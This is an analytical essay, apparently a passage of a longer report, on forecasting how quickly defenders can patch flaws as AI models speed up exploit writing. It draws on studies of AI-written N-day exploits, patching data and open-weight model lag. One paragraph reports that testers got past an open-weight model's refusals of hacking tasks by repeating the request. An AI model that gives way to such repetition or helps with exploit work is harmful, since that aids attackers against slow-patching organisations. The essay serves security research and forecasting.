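Making design ten times faster cuts the total time by less than 8%. Doubling the speed of deployment saves more time than making the other three stages ten times faster. The formula assumes that each stage starts when the previous one ends. Where stages overlap, as when vaccine makers built factories during the trials, the total time is the time taken by the longest chain of steps.

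The attackers' stages need the same treatment. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite an older estimate that turning a flaw into a working exploit takes about three weeks. Suppose attackers start from the patch, which comes out on day 18 of the original 58. With 21 days of work ahead of them, they are ready on day 39, and the slowest machines are open to them for 19 days. If AI cuts the 21 days to a few hours and also makes everything but deployment ten times faster, the total delay falls to 41.8 days, but the slowest machines are now open to this attack for about 40. The defenders have become faster overall and their exposure to patch-based attacks has doubled. (Their exposure to anyone who knew of the flaw before the patch has fallen.)

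AI could realistically cut the time needed to write an exploit from weeks to hours. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview model the code changes from 18 Firefox security fixes, without internet access or the original bug reports. It wrote its first working exploit in under an hour and eight within about 12 hours. It also wrote eight exploits, at about $2,000 each, for a set of 21 Windows kernel flaws, where it had only compiled programs to study. The Firefox tests used the browser's JavaScript engine on its own, so a real attack would have needed more steps. Attackers also still have to find targets and avoid detection.

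These times are much shorter than the wait for a patch, even where updating works well. The median Firefox fix in the test had been public for 19 days before the release that contained it came out. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for automatic updates, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's enrolled devices and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

Some old precautions also lose value, such as keeping detailed bug reports private after a fix. Mozilla ordinarily does this for several months to protect people who update slowly, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), but Xiao's model didn't need the reports.

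### Allowing for failure and stating a range

A forecast based only on successful countermeasures leaves out the failures, which matter most. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance that no vaccine for an engineered virus will be available within ten years. If one does arrive in that time, the forecaster gives it a 50% chance of arriving within one year and an 80% chance within three. The overall chance of a vaccine is then 30% within one year (0.6 × 0.5) and 48% within three (0.6 × 0.8). The median wait is therefore more than three years, compared with one year if only successful vaccines are counted.

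Safeguards in an open-weight model will almost certainly fail to stop misuse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which sometimes refused to help with hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the testers got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times. The forecast therefore has to be about protection outside the model.

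A forecast range for how long one new repair will take should be at least as wide as the spread of past cases, unless there is a good reason to narrow it. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data, when a patch followed disclosure, the middle half of the waits ran from 5.1 to 42.2 days, about a factor of eight.

Adding up the pessimistic estimates for each stage gives too high an upper limit if the stages are independent. With four independent stages, each with a 10% chance of exceeding its pessimistic estimate, the chance that all four do is 1 in 10,000. But delays may be linked, since a company that is slow to detect an attack may also be slow to install the fix, and the right limit is then closer to the sum. A simulation that draws the delays for all stages together from real past cases accounts for these links.

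### Recording the forecast

A forecast can be scored only if it has a date, a probability and a rule for deciding the outcome. *The Patch Deadline Is Becoming an Attacker's Watchlist* (Wes, 2026) gives a 30% chance that, by 31 December 2026, public reports will document at least two separate intrusions or ransomware campaigns on US federal machines covered by a CISA deadline. Each must exploit a KEV-listed flaw in an internet-facing or remote-access system after that deadline has passed.

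The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Wes's forecast will score 0.09 if the answer is no and 0.49 if it is yes. Lower is better, and anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25. It takes an average over many forecasts to show whether someone's probabilities can be trusted. A "no" would be weak evidence that agencies were safe, because only intrusions that become public count towards a "yes".

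Testing a forecasting method on old cases is quicker than waiting for new ones, but it is easy to accidentally give the model evidence that reveals the outcome, such as the public discussion that follows when a software flaw is exploited. *Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability Triage* (2026) therefore sets a decision date for each flaw and uses only evidence that was visible by then.

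### How earlier forecasts have fared

Few published forecasts predict the whole delay in countering a threat. More predict quantities that help determine that delay, such as the number of new flaws or the activity around a single flaw, and their accuracy has been mixed.

In February 2026 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecast a median of 59,427 new CVEs for the year, with a 90% range of 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). The count passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). The median was far too low, and the year's total may exceed the top of a range that already looked too wide to be of much use.

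FIRST's forecast had seemed accurate in the spring. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) counts 20,293 new CVEs from January to April, close to a third of FIRST's median for the year. He reports a 46% overshoot because he compares the count with a February forecast of 43,757, which doesn't match FIRST's published median. When he retrained a model on data through April, it predicted 65,632 for the year. In June, FIRST raised its own forecast to about 66,000 (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*).

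Gamblin's new model implied about 36,400 more CVEs between May and mid-November, but at least 79,700 were published. He had warned that the model assumed current publishing habits would persist, and he put flaws found by AI at less than 1% of the total. If the average pace since May continues, the year's total will be about 118,000, just above FIRST's upper limit.

Forecasts for individual flaws do worse. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings*, tried to predict how often a flaw would appear in public sources, such as exploit code, scanner detections or social media posts. They first used SARIMAX, a standard method that extends past trends and seasonal patterns. It usually needs 50 to 100 observations, but they often had only 10 to 15 days of data. Some forecasts were negative, which is impossible for a count, and the uncertainty range often spanned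 many orders of magnitude.

Poisson regression, a method designed for counts, was steadier, especially with weekly totals. But when they hid the latest data for one flaw and asked the model to predict it, the forecast was too high, because the model kept growing after interest had started to fall. For flaws past their peak, they suggest a simple decay curve:

y(t) = a × e^(−bt) + c

Here y is the number of sightings on day t, a is the size of the burst, b is how fast it fades and c is the level that remains. The curve works only if the peak has passed, which a forecaster can't be sure of at the time. Sightings are also a rough measure of attacks, since many only record people talking about a flaw.

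Sudden bursts of cyber events were hard to forecast long before AI-enabled attacks. *Malware in the Future?* (2017) forecast the number of cyber events that analysts would detect at one organisation. Its forecasts were decent to excellent over all the data but very poor in the strongest bursts. Because bursts occurred in only 36 of the 366 weeks, a model could be accurate on average and still fail when defenders most needed it. *POLAR* (2025), a newer method that uses language models to predict exploitation, responds better to abrupt changes than earlier methods but still often underestimates the first few days of a surge.

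### The adaptation buffer

A forecast also needs the date when many attackers will have the capability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first AI system with a dangerous capability and wide access to that capability.

Toner argues that each new best model costs more to train than the last, but the cost of matching a fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. A permanent ban on access would therefore have to cover more and more people and machines, and would become less and less effective. Toner would rather use the buffer to prepare, for instance by helping utilities improve their security or stockpiling protective equipment. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues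 (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already urged governments to reduce the harm from capabilities that will spread anyway.

The usual measure of the buffer is how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a general index and looks up when a public closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The research group Epoch AI lists several estimates of its own in *Open-weight models*, including *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026).

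| Estimate | Published | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 for most of 2025) |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | **6 to 7 months** |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | **93 days** |

The relevant figures for a hacking campaign are the cybersecurity ones, which are longer. AISI's lower figure comes from short exercises, and its higher one comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2, the open-weight model AISI rated highest, was significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models.

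The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November and 93 days behind a month later. Estimates also tend to leave out levels that no open model has reached. *How far behind are open models?* marks these as pending and excludes them from its results. Dropping these censored cases makes the buffer look too short. For example, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that October's best open-weight model scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, below the 165 of April's Mythos Preview. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

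A six-month buffer is long enough to close most known flaws on most machines. In the 2025 patching data, 13.4% of instances were still open after 182 days. For network appliances, where it takes 369 days to fix half the flaws, about 70% would still be open after six months if the rate of fixing were constant. Six months is shorter than the fastest vaccine development on record and far shorter than any past change of encryption algorithm. Detecting malware and repairing hosted models take much less than six months, but the delay starts again with every new malicious file or jailbreak.

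The buffer also doesn't protect against flaws found after it ends. A company can use the six months to fix old flaws and replace slow procedures, but only replacing the procedures will help with next year's patches.

Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by predicting dangerous capabilities earlier, so that preparation starts before the first system exists, or by delaying wide release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Two weeks can matter a lot when a patch is new. On the 2025 curve, the share of open instances fell from 68% on day 7 to roughly 44% two weeks later. After six months, another two weeks closed only about 0.3% of instances.

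The same model gives a more direct measure of the buffer between a closed model gaining a capability and an open-weight model matching it. In June, Xiao and colleagues showed that a closed model could turn Firefox fixes into exploits. Less than five months later, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, did the same with the open-weight GLM-5.3 for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that the resulting webpages could read files from a visitor's computer, and that the researchers could not repeat this with Chrome.

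By June, Mozilla had moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, which shortens the wait for a fix. But a week still leaves enough time for an attack that takes a model hours.

Forecasts of the lag can also be wrong. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted that open models would catch up on the same day for which Raschka found a gap of 93 days. Doubleword's own wider analysis conflicted with that prediction, because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Much of the catching up had been in coding.

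The buffer could also end suddenly, without a new model release. Toner warns that someone might find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

One group of experts expects AI to help defenders most, because they can search their own code first and fix what they find. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox with help from Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

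Murphy and Stone give a theoretical reason for this optimism, taken from an earlier paper by Garfinkel and Dafoe. Because a program has a finite number of flaws, more searching by both sides helps attackers at first but defenders in the end. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find some at random. If each side finds 10, attackers have about 9 that defenders have missed. If each finds 50, attackers have about 25, and if each finds 99, attackers have about one.

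The calculation assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that every fix reaches every machine at once. Firefox comes closer to the second assumption than most software because it updates itself. The optimists would have to reconsider if AI were still finding as many serious Firefox flaws a year from now, or if attackers were still exploiting new ones as often as before.

Murphy and Stone think the optimists are right about well-equipped companies but wrong about most others, which they call "trailing-edge organizations". These run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. In a UK government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had trained staff in security during the past year. They argue that such firms have coped because skilled attackers are scarce and choose better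 targets. AI makes an extra attack cheap, so being an unattractive target no longer protects them.

In AISI's figures, a run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro, which got less far. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, as saying that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. But cheap tools also help defenders with small budgets. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a break-in.

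Counts of exploited flaws have risen less than Murphy and Stone's argument would suggest. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to the KEV catalog by 27 November, 45% more than the 224 in 2025, while the number of published flaws had at least doubled. But these counts can't settle the question, because the catalog lists a flaw once, however many companies attackers use it against. A better test is whether break-ins rise faster at organisations that patch slowly than at those that patch quickly. If they don't over the next two years, Murphy and Stone are probably wrong.

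Others doubt that past delays are a reliable guide to new kinds of attack. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit after disclosure. A forecaster who used those delays as a reference class for 2026 would have been wrong by a factor of hundreds about how fast somebody could write an exploit. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) points out that a rule for choosing which flaws to patch first may do well on past data but worse once many organisations adopt it, because attackers switch to the flaws it postpones. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his earlier views after a wave of critical flaws that some called "Black October".

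This objection is much stronger for some stages than for others. The share of KEV instances still open a week after detection hardly changed in four years, and vaccine trials still take months. If installation and trial times keep falling within the ranges recorded in forecasts, past delays are a sound guide to those stages, even while estimates of attackers' speed need replacing every few months.

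*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and finds that AI strengthens some on each side. This gives no single answer for cybersecurity as a whole. The evidence better supports the view that AI helps companies that can both find flaws and push out fixes, and hurts owners of equipment that is slow or impossible to patch. Figures from Firefox are therefore a poor basis for forecasting a hospital network's exposure.
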